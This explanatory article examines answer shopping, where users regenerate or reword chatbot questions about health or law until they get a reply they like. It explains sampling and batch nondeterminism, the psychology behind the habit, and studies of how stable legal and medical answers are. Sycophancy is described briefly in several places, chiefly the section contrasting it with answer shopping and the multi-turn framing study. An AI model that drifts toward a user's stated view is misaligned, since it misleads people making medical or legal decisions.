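# Users regenerating AI responses until they get a preferred medical or legal answer

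## What is answer shopping with a chatbot?

Answer shopping is asking a chatbot the same question repeatedly until it gives an answer the user likes, and disregarding the others. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can reply differently to the same question because they run on large language models, programs that write a reply piece by piece with an element of chance at each step. This variation is harmless when someone is planning a dinner menu, but an answer shopper with a worrying symptom or a quarrel with a landlord may act on the reply they liked.

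In January 2026, OpenAI launched a health version of ChatGPT. In a discussion of the launch on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, one commenter described a friend who trusted ChatGPT more than his doctors. When the chatbot advised caution, the friend blamed oversensitive safeguards, discarded the conversation and started a new one with a reworked prompt. He repeated this until he got a reply he could send to his friends as evidence that he was right. The commenter wrote that he ended up taking so many supplements that he was badly harming his liver and immune system. The account is secondhand, and the commenter did not name the friend or provide medical records.

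A second anecdote is even weaker evidence. In another Hacker News thread, reproduced on the website frontpage, a commenter recalled a sick relative saying, "I know how to work with AI to get the answer." The commenter took this to mean that the relative asks until he hears what he wants, but it could just as well mean that he writes careful prompts.

### Why the same question can bring different answers

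A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and starts over. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes the draw as a "weighted random choice" under the control of a setting called temperature. If token *i* has the score *z_i* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

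p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

In a made-up example, a model replying about a mole has written "this looks" and has only two possible next words, "harmless", with a score of 2, and "suspicious", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the model writes "harmless" 73% of the time. That rises to 88% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 62% at a temperature of 2. The rest of the reply builds on whichever word the model writes, so one unlikely word near the start can change the whole answer.

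Medical researchers noticed early that ChatGPT can reply differently to identical input. Zhu, Mou and colleagues (2024) warned in *The Evaluation of Generative AI Should Include Repetition to Assess Stability* that its replies are sometimes "completely contradictory", and urged anyone testing it to ask each question several times. Jonathan Chen of Stanford Medicine, whom Ruprecht quotes in *5 ways your doctor may be using AI chatbots*, says that asking one question ten times will produce ten different answers. That is close to literally true of the wording. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that at a temperature of 0.7 almost every repeat produced a new text. But ten different texts can all tell the patient to see a doctor, so how often the conclusion changes has to be measured separately.

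Responses can vary even at a temperature of zero, which should prevent variation because the program always takes the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. In the same drift experiments, exact repeats at temperature zero gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and 9% with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

The fullest explanation of why replies to the same prompt vary comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines. Its researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese model, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to and including Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the replies diverged further after that.

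Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. In an extreme case, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model computes its scores from enormous numbers of such additions. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its software picks an order of addition that suits the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. Two people can therefore send the same words a minute apart and get scores that differ in the last digits.

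Thinking Machines rejected the more common explanation, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. Repeating one large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip gave the same result every time. When the researchers rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 Feynman replies were identical. The change slowed the software, and a separate test job took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some tuning. The same calculation can also give a different result on another chip or software version, so the numbers may differ slightly when a request goes to a different server. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how token probabilities vary across batch sizes and graphics processors.

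Differences this small matter only when the top two tokens have nearly equal scores. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model over 32,640 steps, first with each text alone and then in batches of 32. The top-ranked token changed at 62 steps, or 0.19%, and at each of these the two leading scores were within 0.05 of each other. Running the texts alone a second time changed nothing. But a reply contains many steps, and one changed token can change the rest of the reply. In their tests on mathematics word problems, 53.8% of the written solutions differed somewhere between the two conditions before the researchers applied a remedy. According to *M-GATE* (2026), a test of language skills, temperature zero leaves variation only at near-ties, whereas ordinary sampling can change the answer wherever the model is less than certain.

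Few people asking about a mole will change the temperature setting. Zhu and colleagues mention that it is available through the programming interface that software developers use, but some of the newest models restrict it there too. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave temperature out of their requests. According to AWS's documentation page *Claude Fable 5*, that earlier model, released in June 2026, accepts only a temperature of 1.0 or none at all. A clinic that builds an advice service on such a model cannot set the temperature to zero.

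### What counts as answer shopping

Variation gives the user something to choose from. Shopping begins with how the user chooses, and it has three features.

In answer shopping, the user repeats a question by regenerating the response (having the chatbot produce a new answer to an unchanged prompt, usually with a button), typing the question again or asking it in a new chat. They stop because of what an answer concludes, and they disregard the other answers when deciding what to believe or do.

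Some chatbots make it easy to disregard unwanted answers. Google's *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps* describes arrows for switching between versions of a reply, so users can still see the ones they rejected. But on OpenAI's forum, ZhurinovBeket complained in *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?* that a regenerated reply wipes out the one before, and a respondent confirmed that the "Try again" button replaces the old text. Another user wrote in *Urgent regression* (2026) that the arrows for paging back appeared in August 2026 but vanished after some reloads and survived others. Users in these two forum threads reported sometimes losing the answers they had passed over, but that doesn't establish what ChatGPT does for everyone.

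Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about exercises for a sore knee, gets eight paragraphs and wants fewer. According to Dartmouth's *How do I regenerate responses to my prompts?*, the regenerate icon offers a "More Concise" option next to "Try Again". She uses it and stops when the reply is short enough. She has repeated the question, but she is not answer shopping, because she stopped based on the reply's length. Regenerating the reply may also have changed the advice, though she wasn't looking for that.

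A man who asks three times whether two medicines are safe together, and then compares the replies, is seeking something like a second opinion, not answer shopping. He decided to ask three times before he started, and he uses all three replies, much as Zhu and colleagues advise researchers to do. He would be shopping if he got two warnings and one all-clear and kept only the all-clear.

In the clearest case of answer shopping, a user describes a mole, reads that a doctor should look at it, and regenerates the response until one calls the mole harmless. This case has all three defining features. She is shopping even if the mole is harmless, because the definition depends on how she got the answer, not on whether it is true. Another user might also have rejected a warning, but if he reads "harmless" on the first try and stops, he is not shopping because he asked only once.

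Rewording is harder to classify. A tenant asks whether he can break his lease without paying, learns that he probably owes the rent, and tries again in different words. If he adds that the heating has been out for a month, he is asking a new and better question. People often need that second attempt. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026) describes research in which participants often gave a chatbot too little information for a diagnosis. But if the tenant keeps the same facts and asks the chatbot to confirm that no landlord could hold him to such a lease, he is framing the question, which means wording it to favour one answer. He is asking essentially the same thing again, and if he stops at the first yes and disregards the other answers, he is shopping. The same is true if he leaves out an unfavourable clause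 of the lease on the second try. A fair test is whether the new version adds a fact that a lawyer would have wanted to know.

Framing may also be the more powerful tool. In the research that AAFP describes, slight changes in wording or emphasis frequently led to dramatically different advice. The drift experiments showed a similar effect on a smaller scale. With GPT-4o mini at temperature zero, altering the prompt raised the share of distinct outputs from 0.24 to 0.57. The Hacker News friend also adjusted his prompts between attempts, though the commenter did not say whether he added facts. Shopping is the more likely explanation because he dismissed every warning along the way.

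Answer shopping differs from sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, though the two are easily confused. In sycophancy, the user objects to an answer, the objection becomes part of the text the model responds to, and the next reply shifts towards the user's view. When the user regenerates an answer instead, the model starts again from the original prompt, which contains no sign of the user's disappointment, so any bias in the result can come entirely from the user's choice among answers. Users could therefore shop for answers from a model with no tendency to flatter, as long as its answers varied, while a model that always gave the same answer to the same prompt could still be sycophantic.

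Real users combine the two methods. The respondent on OpenAI's forum suggested typing "regenerate" into the chat to keep the old reply visible, which also leaves it in the text that the model works from. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* found that reusing earlier answers made outputs a little more alike (for GPT-4o mini, 0.20 distinct with reuse against 0.24 without), so a clean start may offer slightly more variety. The friend described on Hacker News seems to have used both methods. The commenter said the friend got better at getting ChatGPT to agree with him the more he talked to it, and deleted the conversations where he failed.

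### How common is it?

Nobody appears to have measured how common answer shopping is. There are figures for how many people ask chatbots health questions, and some for how often people repeat a request of any kind.

Most of the figures on health use come from OpenAI, which has a health product to sell, so they deserve some caution. Michigan Public (2026), citing the company, reports that hundreds of millions of people consult ChatGPT every week for wellness advice. The Alberta Doctors' Digest, a Canadian physicians' magazine, gives OpenAI's figure as more than 230 million people asking health questions. Bove (2026), in *OpenAI suggests ChatGPT play doctor*, describes a company survey in which three in five Americans said they had recently used AI tools for health or healthcare queries. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) counts nearly 2 million messages a week about health insurance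 alone and reports that seven in ten healthcare conversations take place outside normal clinic hours. That share is not very surprising, because a 40-hour clinic week covers only about a third of people's waking hours, but it does mean that many people read their answer when no doctor's office is open to check it. There seems to be no comparable count for legal questions.

The best data on repeated requests come from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort the users' messages by type. In 4.77% of messages, the user sent the same prompt again. In another 26.51%, the user tried again with feedback, such as a correction or an added detail.

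Neither number measures answer shopping, and each could overstate or understate it. Many people repeat a prompt for other reasons, such as a reply that broke off or a dull poem. The count covers only typed messages, so it misses every use of a regenerate button. It also treats each conversation separately, so when someone deletes a chat and starts again, the new message counts as an initial request. Within a chat, a substantial rewording counts as a new request, a class that makes up 40.40% of messages. The 4.77% may therefore include none of the Hacker News friend's attempts, even if they went on for a month.

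Companies can count how often users regenerate responses. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) defined a "retry rate" as the share of a chatbot's responses that users regenerate at least once. They used 50 million partial conversations from Chai, an app for chatting with invented friends and characters, with records of whether the user had asked for another response. They published only relative changes, not an overall rate. Versions of the chatbot that used user feedback to pick replies cut retries by about 8%. They also assumed that users who regenerated a response were dissatisfied with it. That is probably right most of the time on a companion app, but a retry doesn't show whether the user found the reply badly written or simply unwelcome.

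## Why do people keep asking until they like the answer?

People tend to accept good news quickly and look harder at bad news. Psychologists treat this as a form of motivated reasoning, in which wanting a particular conclusion affects how someone gathers and weighs evidence. Kunda (1990) argued that people who want to be accurate choose the method that seems most appropriate, while people who want a particular conclusion choose the method that seems most likely to produce it. Asking a chatbot again can serve either goal. The man with the two medicines asks three times to check the answer, while the woman with the mole regenerates the response because she wants a different one.

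No experiment seems to have followed people as they regenerated a chatbot's answers until they liked one. The explanation therefore relies on research into medical tests and web searches, and on a few studies in which people read a single chatbot reply.

### Waiting for the strip to turn green

The closest precedent is an experiment that the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez published in 1992. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* reprints the psychologist Dan Gilbert's description of it. Ditto and Lopez told volunteers they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each volunteer put a drop of saliva on a test strip and waited to see whether it would turn green. Some believed green meant they had the deficiency, and others believed it meant they were healthy.

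The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so everyone saw the same result. This was good news for the volunteers who feared green and bad news for those who hoped for it. Those who hoped for green waited much longer before accepting the result and retested themselves more often. Only the meaning of the colour differed between the groups, so the strip itself cannot explain the difference.

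The same researchers asked people to judge a student's intelligence from cards containing unflattering information. People turned over one card at a time and could stop once they reached a firm conclusion. Those who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked him kept going, apparently looking for something good about him.

In both experiments, as in answer shopping, people chose when to stop gathering evidence, and the results they had seen affected that choice. The saliva test is the closer parallel because it concerned the volunteers' own health and they could repeat it. However, its plain paper could not turn green however long they waited, whereas a chatbot's answer can change on the next try, so a user who refuses to accept a warning may get the answer they wanted.

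The long waits may not reflect wishful thinking, because someone who feels perfectly well has good reason to doubt a test that reports a dangerous deficiency and to check it again. *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* describes an experiment that makes this reasonable doubt less likely to fully explain the waits. Participants judged whether they were in a desirable state, which brought more rewards than losses, or an undesirable one, which brought more losses than rewards. They could not control which state they were in, and they earned the most by judging accurately. They still leaned towards the desirable state, needing a smaller proportion of supporting evidence to conclude that they were in it and stopping their collection of evidence sooner.

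The asymmetry is harder to find among people who test themselves in everyday life. In the survey *How do people respond to self-test results?*, 81.4% of the 108 people with an abnormal result had confidence in it, as did 78.1% of the 411 people with a normal result. Fewer than 4% of either group had no confidence. The survey covered results that people already had, so it could have missed some who waited or retested before believing theirs. Even so, it suggests that most people accept bad news from a medical test, and that people who regenerate AI answers until they like one may also be a minority.

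### How beliefs get into the question

The way people word a question can bias the answers they get. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) ran 21 studies with 9,906 people. They found that people often word a search to fit what they already believe, get matching results and keep the belief. This is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that agrees with an existing belief. It can happen even when people don't want the belief to be true. Someone who fears that a headache means a tumour may search for "headache brain tumour" while hoping to be wrong.

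In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on topics such as caffeine and nuclear energy, then wrote a search term to learn more. Most searches were neutral, with between 9% and 34% leaning one way or the other, depending on the topic. People's beliefs predicted the slant of their searches only weakly, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.34 when another 713 people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about.

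The researchers randomly assigned people slanted search terms to measure the effect on their beliefs. Some googled "nuclear energy is good" and others "nuclear energy is bad", and their opinions afterwards differed in the direction of the words they had typed. The same happened on all six topics in this set of studies. The search terms also affected behaviour. Among 346 Dutch students, 52% of those who had looked up the benefits of caffeine chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home, against 36% of those who had looked up the risks.

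Chatbot replies had a similar effect. Leung and Urminsky showed 774 people a ChatGPT reply, from the older GPT-3.5 model, to one of two opposite queries on a topic. Opinions on gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy then differed between the two groups by about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect, even though the replies acknowledged the opposing view. Google's results had a larger effect on opinions about nuclear energy (1.39 standard deviations) and a smaller one on opinions about crime rates (0.29). Because the researchers chose the queries, the study doesn't show how often people ask chatbots slanted questions.

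Searching a second time didn't seem to make people more open-minded. Researchers asked 130 people to look up caffeine's health effects using their own search terms, and had half of them search again. If people had noticed the slant in their first results, the second search should have weakened the correlation between their initial and final beliefs. The correlation was 0.73 after two searches and 0.58 after one, though with so few people the difference could be due to chance.

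Broader information worked better, but most of the original disagreement remained. In a study of 751 people, some searched for caffeine in their own words and others had to use "caffeine health benefits and risks". A one-point difference in initial belief predicted a 0.64-point difference in final belief among people who used their own words, and a 0.55-point difference among those who used the balanced search. In another study, people had to consider, before searching, how the opposite search term might have changed their beliefs. This reduced the gap between those who looked up benefits and those who looked up risks by about half.

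The researchers also tested broader answers by having 793 people ask a ChatGPT-based chatbot their own question about age and mental ability. One version was designed to give the most relevant answer and the other a balanced answer with several perspectives, both in about 250 words. People who got the balanced version had a more positive view afterward of how mental abilities change with age, averaging 3.98 against 3.40. They found the answers just as useful and relevant as the other group did. The study measured opinions, so it doesn't show whether the balanced answers brought people closer to the truth.

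Some AI products already broaden questions, though not reliably. Leung and Urminsky noticed that Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing changed "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons" before searching. Bing didn't do this for every query, and when they tested it with queries about caffeine, slanted wording affected beliefs again.

In the four studies that asked, only 5% to 11% of participants said they chose their words to confirm what they already believed, and the effects remained when the researchers excluded those participants. People may not recognise or admit such a motive, but the tenant who wants to break his lease could easily frame his question in his own favour without noticing.

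It is harder for users to discard a warning by regenerating the answer without noticing, because they have just read it. Balanced answers may also have less effect on answer shoppers than on Leung and Urminsky's participants, who changed their views somewhat when they saw the other side, because answer shoppers have already seen the other side and dismissed it. Leung and Urminsky caution that their findings may not extend to people who hold strong views and resist changing them.

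### Why the welcome answer is convincing

Once users get an answer they like, they may see little in its quality that would make them keep looking. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested whether people without medical training can tell good AI advice from bad. They took 150 questions that people had asked doctors on the online platform HealthTap and generated new answers with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Four physicians graded the AI answers for accuracy, and 44% ended up in the low-accuracy group.

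One question was whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explaining that the usual cause is a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3's answer was that surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. That sounds cautious and sensible, and a patient would need to know some medicine to see the problem with it.

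In the main comparison, 96 people rated answers without knowing their source. They judged the high-accuracy AI answers valid 95% of the time, the low-accuracy ones 87% of the time and the doctors' answers 81% of the time. They also imagined being the patient and rated how likely they would be to follow the advice, from 1 to 5. The averages were 4.00 for high-accuracy AI answers, 3.85 for low-accuracy ones and 3.68 for doctors' answers, but these differences could be due to chance.

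Knowing that an answer comes from a machine may not protect chatbot users from trusting a bad one. In another experiment with 100 people, Shekar and colleagues labelled answers as coming from a doctor, AI or a doctor assisted by AI. The label made no significant difference to how much people trusted the low-accuracy answers.

These results come from actual AI answers, so they are more direct evidence than the saliva test, but they have limits. Current models are far more capable than GPT-3. An answer could also count as "low accuracy" without being plainly wrong, if three of the four physicians marked it "maybe" and none marked it "no". The participants had no illness to worry about and saw only one answer to each question. An answer shopper has already read a conflicting answer, which might make them warier of the one they like.

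Reading a warning might not change a user's mind. The friend described on Hacker News had read ChatGPT's warnings, but he blamed them on its safeguards, so he could dismiss them and still trust the answers he liked.

### When relief fades

Some people ask again even though they liked the answer. Clinicians call this reassurance seeking. It is common in health anxiety, a persistent and excessive worry about illness, and in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people feel driven to repeat certain acts to relieve distressing thoughts. A person with health anxiety might ask whether a mole is harmless, read that it is and feel better. An hour later she wonders whether she described it properly and asks again. The brief relief after each answer strengthens the habit of asking.

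An answer shopper stops after getting a welcome answer, but someone seeking reassurance may keep asking even if every answer is welcome. She also finds it hard to disregard bad answers, because one alarming reply can outweigh many calm ones. Since a chatbot's answers vary, asking repeatedly makes her more likely to get an alarming one. If one reply in 20 tells her to see a doctor urgently, she has a 64% chance of getting at least one such reply when she asks 20 times.

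For most people, reassurance seems to last longer than that. Of the 411 people in the self-test survey who had a normal result, almost 96% felt reassured and 78% took no further action. 6% consulted a doctor, and none decided to test themselves for other diseases.

The clinical account of reassurance seeking is based on people who took their worries to doctors and relatives. Applying it to chatbots is an inference, but it seems reasonable. A doctor may notice the fifth call in a week and a relative may lose patience, but a chatbot will answer the same question at any hour, as often as someone asks. Exposure and response prevention, a standard treatment for OCD, helps patients tolerate doubt without asking again. Encouraging users to compare several answers could therefore help someone who is shopping for a preferred answer but make things worse for someone with OCD.

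## How often does the answer change when the question is asked again?

How often regenerating an answer changes its conclusion depends mainly on the model and the question. On a set of difficult legal disputes, leading models from late 2024 gave conflicting verdicts on between a tenth and a half of the questions. On a set of medical dilemmas, models about a year newer usually made the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten.

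A chatbot's stability on a question is the share of its answers that reach the most common conclusion when the identical question is repeated. If a user asks a chatbot the same question about a tenancy dispute 20 times, and it sides with the landlord 14 times and the tenant six times, its stability on that question is 70%. When only two conclusions are possible, stability can't fall below 50%.

### Legal questions

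*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) uses a test built from 500 US federal appeals court cases. These courts usually sit in panels of three, and one judge dissented in every case selected, so each side had a serious argument. An OpenAI model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. It also changed the names, because the original rulings were almost certainly in the tested models' training data. Each question ended by asking which party should win.

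The researchers asked every question 20 times at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to minimise variation. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave conflicting verdicts on 10.6% of the questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o on 43.0% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. All three models are now old. The Claude version dates from October 2024 and the GPT-4o version from November 2024.

A question counted as unstable if even one of its 20 answers differed from the rest. Many of GPT-4o's and Gemini's unstable questions had a stability just under 100%, so a user who asked one of them twice would usually have got the same verdict both times. The percentages show how often a persistent user could find a conflicting answer in 20 tries, which is more often than any two answers would conflict.

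A legal expert read pairs of conflicting answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The models had weighed the arguments differently from one run to the next. In one dispute, they upheld a restriction on commercial speech in some runs and sided with the other party in others, depending on whether they judged that the restriction went further than necessary. A user who rejects one such answer and keeps the other will therefore have a respectable legal argument, but nothing in the text will show that the model usually reaches the opposite conclusion.

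Nearly every question that got conflicting verdicts from one model got a consistent verdict from at least one of the other two. Only 24 questions got conflicting verdicts from all three, about twice the number expected by chance. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also tested o1, an early reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. It gave conflicting verdicts on 14 of 50 questions, or 28%, at a temperature of 1, which OpenAI does not let users change. With so few questions, the true rate could be anywhere from 16% to 40%.

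A model can also answer one version of a case consistently and another inconsistently. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal 100 times at a temperature of 0.7, varying how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent (an earlier ruling) favoured upholding the conviction or reversing it. When precedent favoured upholding it, GPT-4o did so in 49 of 50 runs. When precedent favoured reversal, it still upheld the conviction in about three-quarters of the runs. Posner and Saran suspect that the model tends to uphold whatever the lower court decided, which would have conflicted with precedent in those runs. Someone hoping for a reversal would have had about a one in four chance on each try when precedent favoured it, and one in 50 when precedent favoured upholding the conviction.

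A later experiment in *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a newer model and a more ordinary case. A passenger badly hurt in a car accident was owed $750,000 for pain and similar harms under Nebraska law, but Kansas law capped the sum at $250,000. The model had to decide which state's law applied. In half of the versions, it had to follow a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident governs. In the other half, it had to follow a looser standard that favours the state with the closest relationship to the case, which the experiment treated as the state where both parties lived.

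In Posner and Saran's tests, GPT-5 gave the legally expected answer in all 200 runs at a temperature of 1, and so did Gemini 3 Pro. The older models they tested gave it in 50% to 92% of runs. Among 61 federal judges who had decided the same case in an earlier experiment, only 52% gave that answer. Posner and Saran doubt that all the other judges were mistaken, because a loose standard leaves room for judgement.

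The materials in this case point towards one answer, which makes it easier than a split appeal, so GPT-5's perfect record isn't directly comparable with GPT-4o's 43%. But GPT-4o departed from the expected answer in 10% of runs on the accident test, so some of the improvement seems to come from the newer models themselves. Nobody appears to have repeated the split-appeals test with the models in use at the end of 2026.

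### Medical questions

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* that medical dilemmas do not produce the most variation in answers, even though doctors themselves disagree about them. Their test, VALUEPRISM, has 50 cases, each with two medically reasonable courses of action. In one, the doctor must decide whether to hold a patient in a psychiatric emergency against their will. A language model drafted the cases, and physicians rejected more than half of the drafts they reviewed.

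Twelve models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, answered each of 50 cases ten times at a temperature of 1. The median model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases. Twenty-five physicians also answered each case once. In 24 of the cases, neither of the two options had the support of more than 70% of the physicians.

On average, there was almost no correlation (-0.005) between how much a model's recommendations varied on a case and how much the physicians disagreed about it. So a patient can't find out whether doctors would agree by asking a chatbot the same question repeatedly and seeing whether its recommendation changes.

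The researchers instructed the models to pick one of two options, which could have made the models look more decisive than they are. To check, they removed that instruction and retested ten models. About 99% of the responses recommended one option anyway. But the prompt still listed both options, and few patients will set out their choices so clearly. A person who only describes a problem leaves more room for the answer to change.

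*Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026) also found that the models' answers varied less than the doctors'. The study used a survey in which 137 physicians had rated how likely they were to raise services such as diet advice with two imaginary patients. Seven models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1, each completed the survey 137 times. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median standard deviation of the ratings was between 0.40 and 0.55 for the models and between 0.77 and 1.39 for the physicians, depending on the patient and the length of the visit.

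The prompts in that study differed, because each run told the model to answer as a different imaginary physician, with a given age, sex and type of practice. If that had any effect, it probably added variation, so repeats of a single prompt would have varied even less. A more serious limit of both medical studies is that they compare one model's repeated answers with the answers of many different doctors. Neither asked one doctor the same question on several days, which would be the closest human equivalent of regenerating.

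### What rewording adds

In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of repeating a question and of changing its framing. They took treatments from Cochrane reviews, which pool the results of clinical trials, and wrote pairs of questions that leaned in opposite directions. One question might ask how effective a treatment is and the other how ineffective it is, or one might ask whether it is safe and the other whether it is dangerous. Eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered the questions, and both questions in a pair came with the same summaries of the relevant trials.

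Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled the treatment's effect on the medical outcome in each answer as higher, lower, the same or uncertain. The researchers also collected pairs of answers to the same positively framed question. These pairs agreed 76.2% of the time, compared with 72.0% for pairs of answers to oppositely framed questions.

Framing therefore added about four percentage points of disagreement to the 24 that regenerating alone produced on these questions. But the 24 points overstate how often a verdict reverses, because a pair also counted as disagreeing if one answer found no difference and the other found the evidence uncertain. Neither answer would encourage a patient much. Some disagreements may also be Gemini's scoring errors. The researchers counted only agreement, so their figures don't show how often a leading question gets the answer it leans towards.

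Framing had a larger effect in longer conversations. In the positive version, an imaginary user asked how effective a treatment was, said it had worked for a friend and had good reviews online, asked for confirmation that it was safe, and finally thanked the chatbot for recommending it. The negative version did the opposite. Answers in the two versions agreed 70.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% when the researchers ran the same conversation twice. The gap was almost eight points, compared with three for single questions. It tended to widen with each message, though not for GPT-5.1 or for one version of the medical model HuatuoGPT. These conversations mix framing with sycophancy, because the user's opinion is obvious by the end.

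Yun and colleagues found no significant difference in how easily everyday and technical language swayed the models, although they had expected everyday language to sway them more. With plain wording, agreement was 75.5% for repeated questions and 71.9% for opposite framings, almost the same as with technical terms. They tested only two types of question, and the models had the trial summaries to work from. A chatbot that searches for its own evidence might find different sources when the question changes.

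Rewording a case without changing its substance had a small effect in the VALUEPRISM study too. Chandak and colleagues first reran the original cases on three models, and 3% of the recommendations changed. They then rewrote the sentences that carried the ethical conflict, changing every word in the most extreme version, and fewer than 9% of recommendations changed. When they reversed the ethical considerations in a case, making it a different situation, still only 23% changed.

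Older models changed their answers much more easily. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, gave 15 models 138 scenarios and asked each model, in nine different wordings, whether an insurance policy covered the loss. In one scenario, a contractor with cover for "landscaping" installed a trampoline that later injured a child. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, the model gave both verdicts at least once. GPT-4, the most capable of the 15, gave the same verdict to all nine wordings for only five scenarios. The researchers warned that this invites "prompt shopping" by anyone with a stake in the outcome.

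GPT-4, at least, was more consistent than the result suggests. In 125 of the 138 scenarios, it gave the same verdict for at least seven of the nine wordings. The exceptions often came from tangled questions, such as whether the model disagreed with a statement that the policyholder was not covered. People also find such questions hard, so some of the reversals are probably misreadings. Most of the other models were small, and several had not been trained to follow instructions.

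A user who pushes a model towards a conclusion can also change its behaviour without getting the result they wanted. In a variation on the war crimes experiment, Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. It became no more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant, but its tendency to follow precedent disappeared. In several answers it mentioned the defendant's good works after the war and then dismissed them.

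Repeating a question and rewording it affect a model differently, so reducing the inconsistency caused by one may not reduce that caused by the other. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), a study of models that grade other work, found that a model can become more consistent when a question is repeated while becoming more sensitive to its wording, or the reverse.

### Why the figures differ so much

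Part of the gap between the legal and medical results comes from how the studies counted disagreement. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme called a legal question unstable if even one of 20 answers differed from the rest, while the VALUEPRISM study called a medical case near-unanimous even if one of ten did. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of giving its less common answer on each try. The legal study would label that question unstable 64% of the time, and the medical study would label it near-unanimous 91% of the time.

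How often the answer changes also depends on what counts as the same answer. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) reports five runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, on clinical questions that can have several correct items. In one test, all five runs earned the same score on 70.5% of the questions but listed the same items on only 29.7%. In the other tests, the share of questions with identical lists ranged from 42% to 75%. Each test's average score never moved by more than a point from run to run, so a model's published results can look steady even when individual patients get different answers.

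Other researchers compare texts by computing how similar they are in meaning. In *Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026), a model wrote 20 exercise plans for each of six imaginary people, and average similarity ranged from 0.88 to 0.94, where 1 is the maximum. These scores suggest that the general content was consistent, but a similarity score can miss a reversal, because two replies with opposite meanings may differ only by the word "not". Yun and colleagues found that opposite framings lowered similarity by no more than 0.03 for any model, even though the conclusions agreed less often.

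Answers to open questions can also change in more ways than answers that choose between two parties. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model listed the legal issues in 50 court judgments twice, with identical settings. The two runs produced matching lists for 30 judgments, but for the other 20, at least one issue appeared in only one run. The runs agreed with each other about as well as the model agreed with a human expert. Similarly, a tenant who asks an open question about a messy dispute could get a second reply that includes a possible defence missing from the first, even if the two replies don't contradict each other.

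How often an answer changes probably depends most on how hard the question is for that particular model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested Jev, a model that grades written answers by estimating the probability that they meet a given requirement. Over five passes, about 3% of its verdicts on chemistry answers changed at least once, all of them where its average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5. Chatbots don't show users a probability like this, but GPT-4o fits the same pattern in the war crimes case, where its answers varied when the considerations conflicted and hardly at all otherwise.

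In such close cases, a detail can decide the answer. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) describes one prompt that asked whether the documents for a blood glucose meter met a testing requirement. Over five runs, the model gave all three available verdicts. In two runs it picked out different studies from the same document and reached opposite conclusions, and in the other three it answered that it could not determine whether the requirement was met. Answers may vary less when the question is more specific. In the exercise study, the plans were most similar for a patient recovering from colon cancer and least similar for a healthy adult, who could safely do almost anything.

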